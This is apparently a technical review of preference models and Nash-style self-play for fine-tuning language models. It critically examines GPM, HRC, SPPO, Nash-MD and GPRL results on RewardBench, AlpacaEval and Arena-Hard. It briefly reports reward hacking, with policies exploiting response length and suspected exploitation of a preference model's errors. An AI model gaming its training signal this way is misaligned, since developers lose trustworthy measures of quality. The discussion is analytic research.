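The simplest general preference model is a pairwise classifier. The developer joins the prompt and two responses into one text and trains a language model to output the probability that the first response is better. Munos and colleagues did this for summaries, with an input that asked the model to answer 1 or 2 for the better summary. The output for A against B does not constrain the outputs for other pairs, so a classifier can represent any pattern of preferences.

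This freedom requires many more model calls. A reward model scores each response once, so 100 responses take 100 calls. A pairwise classifier takes one call for each of their 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 calls to cover both orders.

The order of the responses also affects the output, as it does for LLM judges. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, shuffling the order during training reduces this effect, but the output remains highly asymmetric. The estimates of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) may then not add up to 1, and the guarantee that the Nash policy stays within the top cycle depends on their doing so.

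### One vector per response

The General Preference Model (GPM), which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces, avoids both problems. It computes a vector for each response separately and derives the preference between two responses from their vectors. In two dimensions, if y has the vector (a, b) and y′ has (a′, b′), the score of y over y′ is

s(y ≻ y′) = a·b′ − b·a′,

and the win rate is σ(s). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two win rates always add up to 1. Larger versions give each response four, six or eight numbers, apply the formula to each pair of coordinates and add up the results. The language model runs once per response, and the rest is cheap arithmetic.

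Wang and colleagues used the two-dimensional formula to rate whole models, and it reduces to Bradley-Terry if b is 1 for every response.

Geometrically, the score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from y to y′. The earlier example of three models equally spaced on a circle corresponds to three vectors of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866).

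The scores are

- s(A ≻ B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866;
- s(B ≻ C) = (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866;
- s(C ≻ A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866.

Since σ(0.866) is about 70%, each response beats the next 70% of the time. The trained models can represent much stronger preferences because, although they fix the length of every vector at 1, they divide the score by 0.1 before applying σ, which would turn these 70% majorities into 99.98%. A component called a gate also multiplies the scores by scaling factors it computes from the prompt.

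A trained GPM may contain no cycles, even though it can represent them. In two dimensions, a response beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. If all the responses to a prompt lie within one half circle, they form a ranking, although it may not fit Bradley-Terry. For example, vectors of length 1 at 0, 80 and 170 degrees make the first response beat the second 73% of the time, the second beat the third 73% of the time, and the first beat the third only 54% of the time. These win rates satisfy weak but not strong stochastic transitivity. A GPM can therefore fit some preferences better than Bradley-Terry without predicting any cycles.

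### A response that beats the whole cycle

Two dimensions cannot hold a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. In the 120-degree example, the vectors of A, B and C add up to zero. The score is linear in the opponent's vector, so for any fourth response D,

s(D ≻ A) + s(D ≻ B) + s(D ≻ C) = 0.

No vector for D makes all three scores positive. The same is true of any cycle in two dimensions, because the responses that D beats all lie within one half circle and therefore form a ranking. This matters for fine-tuning because a cycle below a Condorcet winner should not affect an unpenalized Nash policy, but a two-dimensional GPM cannot represent both the cycle and the winner.

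*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit and shows that four dimensions are enough for the example. The first two coordinates represent the cycle and are zero for D. In the other two, A, B and C all have (1, 0) and D has (0, −1), so D has a score of 1 over each of them and beats each one 73% of the time.

They also claim that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model cannot also represent a response, D, that beats every member. Their proof keeps the cycle's vectors fixed, but the cycle they use could fit into two dimensions, leaving the others free to represent D. The limit applies only to cycles whose exact win rates need every available dimension.

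Their own model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), adds an ordinary score r to a GPM term:

s(y ≻ y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + (a·b′ − b·a′).

Suppose D has the same vector as A. With the GPM term alone, D would tie with A, beat B and lose to C. If r is 2 for D and 0 for the others, D beats A 88% of the time, B 95% and C 76%, while the cycle among A, B and C is unchanged.

HRC is a restricted GPM in which two of the coordinates are r(y) and the constant 1. A four-dimensional GPM with no limit on vector length can represent everything that HRC with two cyclic dimensions can. Training may still find the ranking more easily with HRC, because it has a separate score for the ranking.

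### Splitting preferences into a transitive and a cyclic part

HRC's formula follows a general result about games. If no win rate is exactly 0% or 100%, any preference function splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part in only one way. Let ℓ(y, y′) be the log-odds that y beats y′, and let f(y) be the average of ℓ(y, y′) over all the responses in the set, counting y against itself as zero. Then

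ℓ(y, y′) = [f(y) − f(y′)] + c(y, y′).

The bracketed term is the transitive part, which has the form of a Bradley-Terry model with scores f. The remainder c is the cyclic part, which averages to zero over all opponents for each response.

The table applies the decomposition to the three explanations of why the sky is blue, where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C at rate q. The cyclic part favors A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by the same amount. The squares of the two parts add up to the total squared log-odds, so we can calculate the cyclic part's share of that total.

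| q | f for A, B, C | Cyclic part on each pair | Cyclic share of squared log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.55, 0.15, −0.70 | 0 | 0% |
| 55% | 0.20, 0.15, −0.35 | 0.35 | 40% |
| 30% | −0.15, 0.15, 0.00 | 0.70 | 92% |

As in Xing's analysis of Arena votes, a cyclic part does not imply a majority cycle. When q is 55%, the cyclic part favors C over A by 0.35, but A's score is 0.55 higher than C's, so A still beats C. Majorities form a cycle only if the cyclic part outweighs the differences in score.

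Okahara and colleagues build a statistical model on this decomposition, which mathematicians call the combinatorial Hodge decomposition. For n responses, the transitive part has n − 1 free parameters and the cyclic part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, so ten responses give 9 and 36. Sampling noise affects all of them. If labelers were indifferent and every pair had the same large number of labels, about 80% of the measured squared log-odds would be cyclic. A large cyclic share is therefore evidence of real structure only if it exceeds what noise would produce.

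Okahara and colleagues use a prior that pulls small cyclic components toward zero and leaves large ones mostly intact. If the data contain no cyclic part, the estimates are close to those from a Bradley-Terry model. They applied the method to dominance contests between animals, but no one seems to have applied it to preferences between model responses.

They also warn that fitting Bradley-Terry to win-loss data does not recover f, even when every pair has equally many labels, because the fitted scores match each response's average win rate, while f is an average of log-odds. Subtracting a fitted Bradley-Terry model therefore does not isolate the cyclic part.

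### Tests on constructed cycles

Data with built-in cycles can show whether a model is able to learn them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports tests on four such datasets of 216 to 363 instances each. They contain the UltraFeedback cycles described earlier, in which the criterion changes from one pair to the next. Both preference models started from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model.

| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
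|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

No ranking can agree with more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle of three, so Bradley-Terry can score at most 66.7%. It came close to that in three of the four datasets, although the paper likens these results to random guessing, which would score 50%.

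GPM's perfect scores show that the model can represent these cycles and learn them through training, but not that it can distinguish a cycle from a ranking. The datasets contain only cycles, so a model that predicted a cycle for every prompt would also score 100%, although it would do badly on ordinary preferences. The test comparisons also came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, though they used different pairs.

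Huang and colleagues made the task harder by adding a response that beat all three members of the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned which response was best, then toward 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC identified the best response sooner than a four-dimensional GPM and reached a higher final accuracy. A two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle, as one would expect from the geometry.

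*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also gives two examples from UltraFeedback that are meant to show cycles under a fixed criterion. It argues that in each example, some evaluators might prefer A to B, others B to C, and others C to A. The ratings printed with the examples do not support this. In an example about an arts center in Mississippi, C is rated higher than B on three of the four criteria, and higher than A on two of the three where their ratings differ. If each criterion has one vote, C is the Condorcet winner. In the other example, about a school cooking competition, B is rated higher than A on three of the four criteria, but the proposed cycle needs A to beat B.

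Cycles do arise when each criterion has one vote and the criteria measure very different things. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat a benchmark's metrics as voters and language models as candidates. They use results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, that include each model's speed and output length as well as its accuracy. In formal logic, the three metrics rank the models as follows:

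- accuracy: GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5;
- speed: Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4;
- brevity: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5.

These rankings have the same structure as those of Condorcet's three groups, so the majorities form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That number says little about how often cycles occur, because one cycle was enough for a subject to count, and the 22 models with complete results form 1,540 triples. Gordienko and colleagues also checked 198,702 combinations of subject, metrics and models. Majorities were transitive in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Among sets of three metrics, the result depended on how much the metrics had in common:

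| Metrics | Transitive majorities |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

Cycles can be more common elsewhere. On 19 of 80 machine learning datasets from OpenML, no model beat all the others.

Labelers usually make an overall judgment, in which a large advantage on one criterion can outweigh small disadvantages on others, rather than giving each criterion one vote or changing criteria on instruction. The UltraFeedback criteria also probably overlap more than accuracy and speed do, since an untruthful answer is rarely helpful. So cycles made by switching criteria are weak evidence of how often cycles occur in people's preferences.

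### Accuracy on RewardBench

The main comparisons on data without built-in cycles use RewardBench, where a preference model picks the better of two responses, and RewardBench 2, where in most cases it picks the best of four. All the models in the table were trained on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. The GPM and HRC columns show the best result among the dimensions tested.

| Test | Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
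|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, original GPM study | Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, original GPM study | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, retrained | Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, retrained | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

GPM's most impressive gain is its 7.44-point lead over the Bradley-Terry model on Gemma-2B. When Huang and colleagues retrained all the models with common settings, the lead fell to 1.23 points, mainly because the Bradley-Terry score rose by almost five. The new Bradley-Terry model scored 81.56 in RewardBench's Chat section, up from 67.32, and beat every GPM in the original comparison, so the original baseline was evidently weak. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues divided the scores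 by 0.1 during training for every model, while the original study lists that setting only for GPM.

The retrained GPMs had two or four dimensions, while the best original GPM had six. This difference explains little of the change, because the original lead was already 5.58 points with four dimensions.

On the larger Llama model, the differences are small. GPM leads by about a point on RewardBench and is level with Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2. HRC leads by 0.85 points on RewardBench 2, but this is an average over six sections with mixed results. It scored 3.8 points higher than Bradley-Terry on factuality and 4.4 points lower on math.

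Huang and colleagues emphasize results on the Ties section, where several answers are equally valid, as evidence that HRC can handle complex preferences. Every score in that section is a multiple of 1/102, so it probably has 102 questions. HRC beats Bradley-Terry there by one question on the Llama model and two on Gemma.

### From accuracy to cycles

Even a large and reliable gain on these benchmarks could not come from predicting cycles correctly, because the benchmarks contain none. If a prompt has two responses, scoring the better one 1 and the other 0 reproduces the label. If one of four answers is right, scoring it 1 and the rest 0 does the same. A reward model could therefore achieve a perfect result. Many questions also test whether code works or a solution is correct, where cyclic preferences are unlikely.

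Cycles could still matter indirectly. If the training comparisons contained cycles, a reward model could not fit them all, and the resulting compromise could make its scores less accurate on other prompts. But a poor Bradley-Terry fit causes the same problem without cycles, so improved accuracy on those prompts would not show whether cycles or a poor fit had been the cause.

GPM also differs from a reward model in ways unrelated to cycles. It has more outputs, its vectors have a fixed length, and its gate adjusts the scores to the prompt. On the Llama model, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports RewardBench scores for 16 versions of GPM that vary in dimension and in whether they use the gate and the fixed length. All can represent cycles, but their scores range from 90.18 to 91.90, and three are below Bradley-Terry's 90.56. This spread of 1.72 points is larger than the best version's 1.34-point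 lead over Bradley-Terry.

The choice of dimension has a similar effect. On Gemma-2B, going from four dimensions to six raised the score by 1.86 points, and going from six to eight lowered it by 1.29. The original study chose the dimension that scored best on the benchmark itself, which favors GPM because Bradley-Terry had only one version.

HRC's results are just as sensitive. Removing the gate from its best Gemma version lowered its RewardBench 2 score by 1.14 points, nearly all of its 1.23-point lead over GPM. On Llama with four cyclic dimensions, removing the gate raised the score from 70.67 to 71.04, and removing the fixed length raised it to 71.25, above every result in the main comparison. Neither study tests a reward model that has the same number of extra outputs and the same kind of gate but combines everything into one score per response, which would be a useful control.

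HRC's advantage over GPM seems to come from its separate score for the transitive ranking. On RewardBench 2, HRC with two cyclic dimensions beat the four-dimensional GPM by 1.23 points on Gemma and 1.26 on Llama. Apart from the limit on vector length, that GPM can represent everything HRC can, so representing more cycles does not explain HRC's higher scores.

It is also unclear how much of HRC's cyclic term is cyclic. If (m₁, m₂) is the mean of all the vectors, the average value of the term for a response with vector (a, b) is

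a·m₂ − b·m₁.

This is zero for every response only if the mean vector is zero. Otherwise the term favors some responses over others on average, as an ordinary score would. For the Gemma version with two cyclic dimensions, Huang and colleagues measured a mean of about (0.13, −0.51) and acknowledge that the term may carry transitive signal. This mean vector has length 0.53, out of a maximum of 1. If the vectors' directions followed a bell-shaped distribution around the circle with that mean, nearly half of the term's average squared size would be transitive.

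A mean of zero across the whole dataset would not be enough either, because the model compares only responses to the same prompt. The vectors for each prompt can have a nonzero mean even if these means cancel out across prompts.

### What would count as evidence

Neither study reports how often its trained model predicts a cycle among ordinary responses. This would be easy to check with a GPM, because four calls give the win rates for all six pairs of four responses, and so for all four triples. The closest figure is Xing's share of cycles among whole models, which was only slightly above what noise would produce. None of the work discussed here gives a comparable figure for human preferences among responses to one prompt.

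A better test could follow work on competitive games. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) estimated the log-odds of winning for every pair of players directly. They limited the complexity of the table of log-odds instead of assuming each player has a score. They chose the limit using one group of matches and tested the predictions on a separate 30%.

| Game | Bradley-Terry accuracy | Accuracy of the model that allows cycles |
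|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| Men's professional tennis | 65.8% | 65.2% |

The more flexible model does much better in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which one choice of units can counter another, and slightly worse in tennis. Unlike the items in RewardBench, players meet many opponents, so these data can contain cycles. Arena votes look more like the tennis data, since Bakshi and colleagues found that allowing for cycles hardly improved predictions of new votes.

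Even the StarCraft II result does not count only cycles. Lee and Chen report that 70% of triples violate stochastic transitivity according to their fitted model. But they count a violation whenever some player does at least as well against the stronger of two opponents as against the weaker one, which can happen without a cycle.

Researchers could run a comparable test for fine-tuning with the kind of human labels needed to test for cycles, comparing a Bradley-Terry model, a model that can represent cycles, and a reward model with matching extra capacity.

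Accuracy would be an insensitive measure in such a test. A ranking gets at least one comparison wrong in each three-way cycle, so if 3% of triples are cyclic, predicting every cycle correctly raises agreement with majorities by one percentage point over the best ranking. If each majority is 60%, agreement with individual labels rises by only 0.2 points. By the same reasoning, a gain of 7.44 points in agreement with majorities would require at least 22% of triples to be cyclic, close to the 25% expected if coin flips decided every comparison.

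The likelihood of held-out labels is more sensitive because it depends on the predicted win rates, not just on which response is favored. But a model that allows cycles could achieve a better likelihood even on preferences without cycles, if they satisfy weak but not strong transitivity.

A more decisive test would be to select new triples in which the trained model predicts a cycle and collect fresh human labels on all three pairs. If the predicted cycles were real and had 70% majorities, 15 labels per pair would reproduce them in about 86% of triples. If people's preferences instead formed rankings with 70% majorities, the predicted cycles would appear in at most 5% of triples. Testing 100 triples would require 4,500 labels, far fewer than the 80,000 comparisons needed to train the models.

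## Training runs that compare the two objectives

A developer who switches from reward maximization to the Nash objective usually changes two things at once. The preferences come from a general preference model instead of fitted scores, and the policy trains against an opponent that changes as the policy does. Either change can improve the policy for reasons unrelated to preference cycles, so it helps to place each experiment on a grid with the two changes as its axes.

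| | Bradley-Terry scores | General preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization (a response's score does not depend on the current policy) | RLHF with a reward model, DPO | Maximizing the win rate against a fixed policy |
| Nash objective (the opponent changes with the policy) | Self-play on win rates computed from scores | Nash-MD, or self-play with a pairwise classifier, GPM or HRC |

The top right cell exists because a general preference model can also give each response a single score, its average win rate against a fixed policy. Only the methods in the bottom right cell can respond to a cycle by mixing the responses in it. In the bottom left cell, the win rates come from scores, so they contain no cycles.

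### Self-play over a few rounds

Most of the language-model experiments use a self-play method called SPPO. As Huang and colleagues present it, each round replaces the current policy π_t with

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)),

where η sets the size of the step. In practice they sample five responses to each prompt, use the preference model to estimate each one's win rate against the five, and train log(π_{t+1}/π_t) toward η times that win rate minus one half. They then repeat the process with responses from the new policy, for three rounds in all.

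If the win rates come from a Bradley-Terry model, a response with a higher score has a higher P(y ≻ π_t) whatever the current policy is, so every round ranks the responses in the same order. When SPPO with a reward model does better than a single run of reward maximization, something other than intransitive preferences must be the cause. One candidate is that SPPO samples fresh responses in each round.

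Even with cyclic preferences, self-play starts much like reward maximization. The opponent in the first round is the initial policy, so the update favors responses with a high average win rate against that policy. Reward fitting ranks responses the same way if the comparisons come from the initial policy. The cycle can make a difference only after the opponent's policy changes. In the cyclic version of the sky example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 70%. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 10, exact updates give the following policies.

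| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 23% | 45% | 32% |
| After round 2 | 18% | 63% | 19% |
| After round 3 | 21% | 72% | 7% |
| Nash policy | 40% | 40% | 20% |

After three rounds, the policy is closer to the policy that maximizes reward without a penalty, which always answers B, than to the Nash policy. With more rounds at this step size, it would circle the Nash policy without converging. SPPO's convergence theorem applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, with a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows, but the experiments test the policy from the last of three rounds.

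They also use large steps. Huang and colleagues list a regularization weight of 0.001, the reciprocal of η, so η is 1,000. At that value, an advantage of one percentage point in win rate would multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in a single exact update. Real training covers each prompt once per round at a low learning rate, so it changes the policy far less than an exact update would, and the formula gives little indication of how close the final policy is to a Nash policy.

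### Tasks with built-in cycles

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) built tasks with preference cycles to test whether self-play can handle them at all. Their method, SPO, rewards each action by its win rate against the policy's own recent actions. They compared SPO with a reward model, so the comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells of the grid.

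The simplest task has three options and the same kind of cyclic population as Munos and colleagues' three-type example, so the exact Nash policy is known. Over 50 million steps, SPO's average choices matched it almost exactly for a range of group sizes. With the reward model, the policy typically ended up choosing a single option.

Swamy and colleagues strengthened the baseline by refitting its reward model every 16 policy updates, using the policy's latest choices, and by giving the policy a bonus for random choices 100 times as large as SPO's. With a smaller bonus or less frequent refitting, the policy settled on an arbitrary option too early. In theory, refitting the reward model often enough could make it imitate self-play, because its scores would keep changing with the policy, but training became unstable when they refitted it more often.

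Their other cyclic task uses a simulated four-legged robot. A run loses to any run that ends up to 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle. If two runs end in the same slice of the circle, the one farther from the center wins, up to a limit. By symmetry, a Nash policy should end in every direction equally often. The robot trained with SPO did so on average, but only because the direction it ended in moved around the circle during training.

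That distinction matters for a language model because a user talks to one saved version of the policy. A robot that heads north at one stage of training and east at a later one isn't mixing directions at either stage. To get the average behavior, a developer would have to keep many versions and pick one at random for each response, or use an algorithm such as Nash-MD, whose final policy in theory converges to the penalized equilibrium.

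Swamy and colleagues also tested tasks without cycles, in which a hidden reward decided every comparison. SPO matched the reward model or learned faster, and it used about 1 million comparisons, while the reward model used 2.5 million. When they flipped some of the labels at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because fitting a model averages out noise. Self-play can therefore do better or worse than a reward model for reasons unrelated to intransitivity. None of these experiments involved language models.

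### Nash training for summaries

Munos and colleagues compared the two objectives by training language models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a pairwise classifier and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. All policies started from the same fine-tuned model, which was also the reference model, and trained for 10,000 steps. They then used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model, to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points.

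In Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The table gives each policy's win rate against the reward-maximizing baseline.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Blend, 12.5% reference model | 59.8% |
| Blend, 25% | 51.9% |
| Blend, 37.5% | 56.1% |
| Blend, 50% | 50.1% |
| Blend, 62.5% | 43.6% |
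| Blend, 75% | 28.4% |
| Reference model only | 14.8% |

Four more policies, which used a moving average of past parameters, won between 32% and 51%. Two of the 12 policies beat the baseline by more than the margin of error. The 59.8% figure is the best result among variants compared against a single baseline run, so some of the lead may be luck.

Other differences could also account for it. The classifier agreed with human labels about 78% of the time at its peak and the reward model about 76%. The KL penalty's weight was 0.008 in the Nash runs and 0.05 in the baseline, but the weights are not comparable because the penalty is set against win rates in the first case and scores in the second. It is therefore unclear which policy was freer to move away from the reference model. Munos and colleagues write that they did not aim to show that one approach is superior, and that a fair comparison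 would have to account for the quality of the two preference models.

The last row of the table belongs in the top right cell, since its opponent never changed. That run used the same preference model and KL weight as self-play, so comparing the two isolates the effect of a changing opponent. Self-play beat the fixed-opponent policy 78.9% of the time. An effect this large can occur without preference cycles. Against a weak fixed opponent, a policy soon wins nearly every comparison, and further improvement hardly changes its reward. Munos and colleagues also suspect that the policy learned to exploit the preference model's errors on comparisons with that opponent. A reward model's scores have no upper limit, and the reward-maximizing baseline beat the fixed-opponent policy 85.2% of the time.

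The 14 policies, including the starting model and the baseline, form 364 triples, two of which are cyclic. In one, the baseline beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat the 50% blend 50.1% of the time, and that blend beat the baseline 50.1% of the time. Every win in both cycles is within the margin of error. The policy with the 12.5% blend beat every other policy, so it is not part of any cycle.

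Self-play's success on the training objective carried over only partly to the independent judge, PaLM 2. Self-play beat the baseline 74.1% of the time by the classifier's preferences, with the KL penalty included, but 48.9% of the time according to PaLM 2. Part of the gap may come from the penalty, which counts against a policy that has moved far from the reference model. But self-play was trained on the classifier's preferences, so they are a poor test of whether the policy improved.

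### The same algorithm with different preference models

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* comes closer to a controlled test because it keeps the training algorithm fixed and replaces a Bradley-Terry model with a GPM. Every run starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and uses either SPPO or General Preference Optimization (GPO), which replaces the win rate in the SPPO update with the average log-odds of winning.

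That replacement changes where the runs belong on the grid. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so their average over opponents is r(y) minus a constant that is the same for every response. The opponent drops out. If each round multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its average log-odds divided by β, then after T exact rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β).

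This is the reward-maximizing policy with a penalty weight of β/T. With a Bradley-Terry model, GPO therefore belongs in the top left cell and SPPO in the bottom left. With a GPM, both belong in the bottom right, although GPO uses log-odds as the game's payoff.

GPT-4-Turbo compared the policies' responses on AlpacaEval with its own. The table shows the policies' win rates, in percent, after the third round. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the policies' responses were as long as GPT-4-Turbo's.

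| Algorithm, size of preference model | Raw: Bradley-Terry | Raw: GPM | Length-controlled: Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled: GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 17% |
| GPO, 2B | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 20% |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 22% |
| GPO, 8B | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 65% |

GPM leads on raw win rate in all four comparisons but trails in all of them after controlling for length. The same is true with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. LLM judges tend to favor longer responses, so a policy can raise its raw win rate by writing more. The problem grew during training, since after the first round GPM still led on the length-controlled measure in two of the four comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

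*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* suggests that GPM may be better at recognizing thorough answers that cover several aspects of a question. That may be true, and a length correction can penalize useful detail along with padding. But a preference for longer or more thorough answers is transitive, so it is not evidence that GPM helped by representing cycles. In a variant of GPO that adjusts each update for response length, the two preference models scored almost the same after one round, with 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry, a difference of less than one of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

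Results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, don't favor GPM either. After the third round, GPM scored slightly higher than Bradley-Terry in one comparison (8.12 to 8.05) and lower in the other three, including 7.54 to 8.26 for GPO with the 8B preference models.

The two Bradley-Terry columns also compare the objectives without cycles. On the length-controlled measure, reward maximization through GPO beat SPPO by 2.2 points with the 2B reward model and lost by 2.2 points with the 8B one. So differences of a few points can appear in either direction even when there are no cycles.

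AlpacaEval would be a poor test for cycles even with perfect length control. It usually takes one response per prompt, which isn't enough to show whether a policy mixes different responses. It also measures the win rate against a fixed opponent, which the Nash objective does not maximize. If the benchmark's baseline always gave response C in the cyclic sky example, a policy that always answers B would win 70% of the time and the Nash policy only 50%.

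### HRC and its training schedule

Huang and colleagues repeated the SPPO comparison with HRC, the model that adds an ordinary score to a GPM term. They also introduced a training schedule, dynamic self-play (DSPPO), that changes the weight of the two parts from round to round. In round t, the log-odds used for training are

(1 + λ/√t) · (transitive part) + (1 − λ/√t) · (cyclic part),

with λ = 1 in the main experiments. Setting λ to 0 gives SPPO. The table shows results after the third round on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, as win rates against an early version of GPT-4.

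| Preference model and algorithm | 2B preference model | 8B preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with SPPO | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| GPM with SPPO | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC with SPPO | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC with DSPPO | 46.8% | 44.7% |

With the 2B preference models, the full method beats Bradley-Terry by 5.9 points. Replacing Bradley-Terry with HRC under the same algorithm accounts for 2.7 of those points, and the schedule accounts for the other 3.2. With the 8B models, the full method wins by only 1.0 point, and the schedule accounts for 0.1 of it. GPM, the other model that can represent cycles, beats Bradley-Terry by 1.2 points at 2B but trails it by 2.5 at 8B.

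The AlpacaEval results are similar. On the length-controlled measure, HRC with SPPO leads Bradley-Terry by 2.9 points with the 2B models and by less than 0.1 with the 8B models. GPM slightly leads Bradley-Terry at both sizes, unlike in the original GPM study, and its responses are at most 6% longer. GPM's deficit in the earlier runs may therefore have depended as much on training details as on the model itself.

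The schedule makes it hard to attribute the best result to cycles. At λ = 1, the cyclic part has a weight of zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the transitive part has more weight than usual in all three. Huang and colleagues describe this as establishing general quality first and adding finer preferences later. They also tested other values of λ with the 8B preference model. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.13% before training, and the results for each λ are below.

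| λ | Weight of transitive part, rounds 1–3 | Weight of cyclic part, rounds 1–3 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62% |
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66% |
| −2 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27% |

Of these four settings, the policy did best with the least weight on the cyclic part. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the transitive score had a negative weight in every round. Training therefore worked against the model's own measure of quality, yet the policy still improved by about four points. A purely cyclic term averages to zero over opponents and gives no general direction for improvement. The most likely explanation is that the term Huang and colleagues call cyclic contains much of the ordinary ranking, as the nonzero mean of its vectors also suggested.

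Doubling the scores in the first round makes every predicted majority larger, which could help by itself, and a plain Bradley-Terry model could also double its scores. A run with the same schedule for the transitive part and no cyclic part would test this. If it also reached about 42%, the cyclic part would be contributing nothing to the result.

The LLM judges probably didn't cause these ambiguities. Huang and colleagues had one person judge 500 pairs of AlpacaEval responses, and the person agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 442 of them. The ranking of Bradley-Terry, GPM and the full HRC method with the 8B preference models was also the same with three different judges. These checks make it more credible that the best policies are better, but they don't explain why.

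### Online training with several dimensions

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its method, GPRL, builds on GRPO, an online algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. GPRL replaces the score with a six-dimensional GPM, which compares the eight responses in a group separately on each of its three pairs of dimensions. GPRL then scales the results so that every pair has the same spread and combines them into one reward. If the variation becomes concentrated in one pair, a monitor reduces that pair's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

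Both methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained for three epochs. With 8B preference models, AlpacaEval gave these results.

| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 40.51% | 41.92% | 1,893 |
| GPRL with GPM | 48.33% | 56.51% | 1,600 |

GPRL's lead is 14.6 points with length control and 7.8 points without it, so nearly half of the larger figure comes from the correction for GPRL's shorter responses. GPM's largest raw lead after three rounds of SPPO or GPO, also judged by GPT-4-Turbo, was about 4 points, and the policies trained with GPM produced longer responses than their Bradley-Terry counterparts.

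This comparison runs from the top left cell to the bottom right, but it also changes the scaling and adds the monitor. Umer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to resistance to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits whatever the score is most sensitive to, such as length. They argue mathematically that a response that improves on one dimension and gets worse on the others loses overall if the combined losses exceed the improvement. The same argument applies to three ordinary scores, such as accuracy, safety and style, which could use the same scaling and monitor without representing any cycles. The monitor tracks how variation is distributed across dimensions and does not measure whether preferences are cyclic.

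Umer and colleagues also note that with one pair of dimensions and a fixed weight, GPRL reduces to GRPO with a single reward from the preference model. They attribute any gain from additional pairs to the multi-dimensional structure. But one pair can already represent a three-way cycle, so such a gain would be evidence that extra dimensions help, not specifically that representing cycles helps.

GPRL also probably does not find the Nash policy of its own preference model. It divides each pair's results by their spread, which changes the weight of that pair, and the spread depends on the current policy. Even if training converges, it is solving a different game from the one the GPM defines.

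### Images and sequential play

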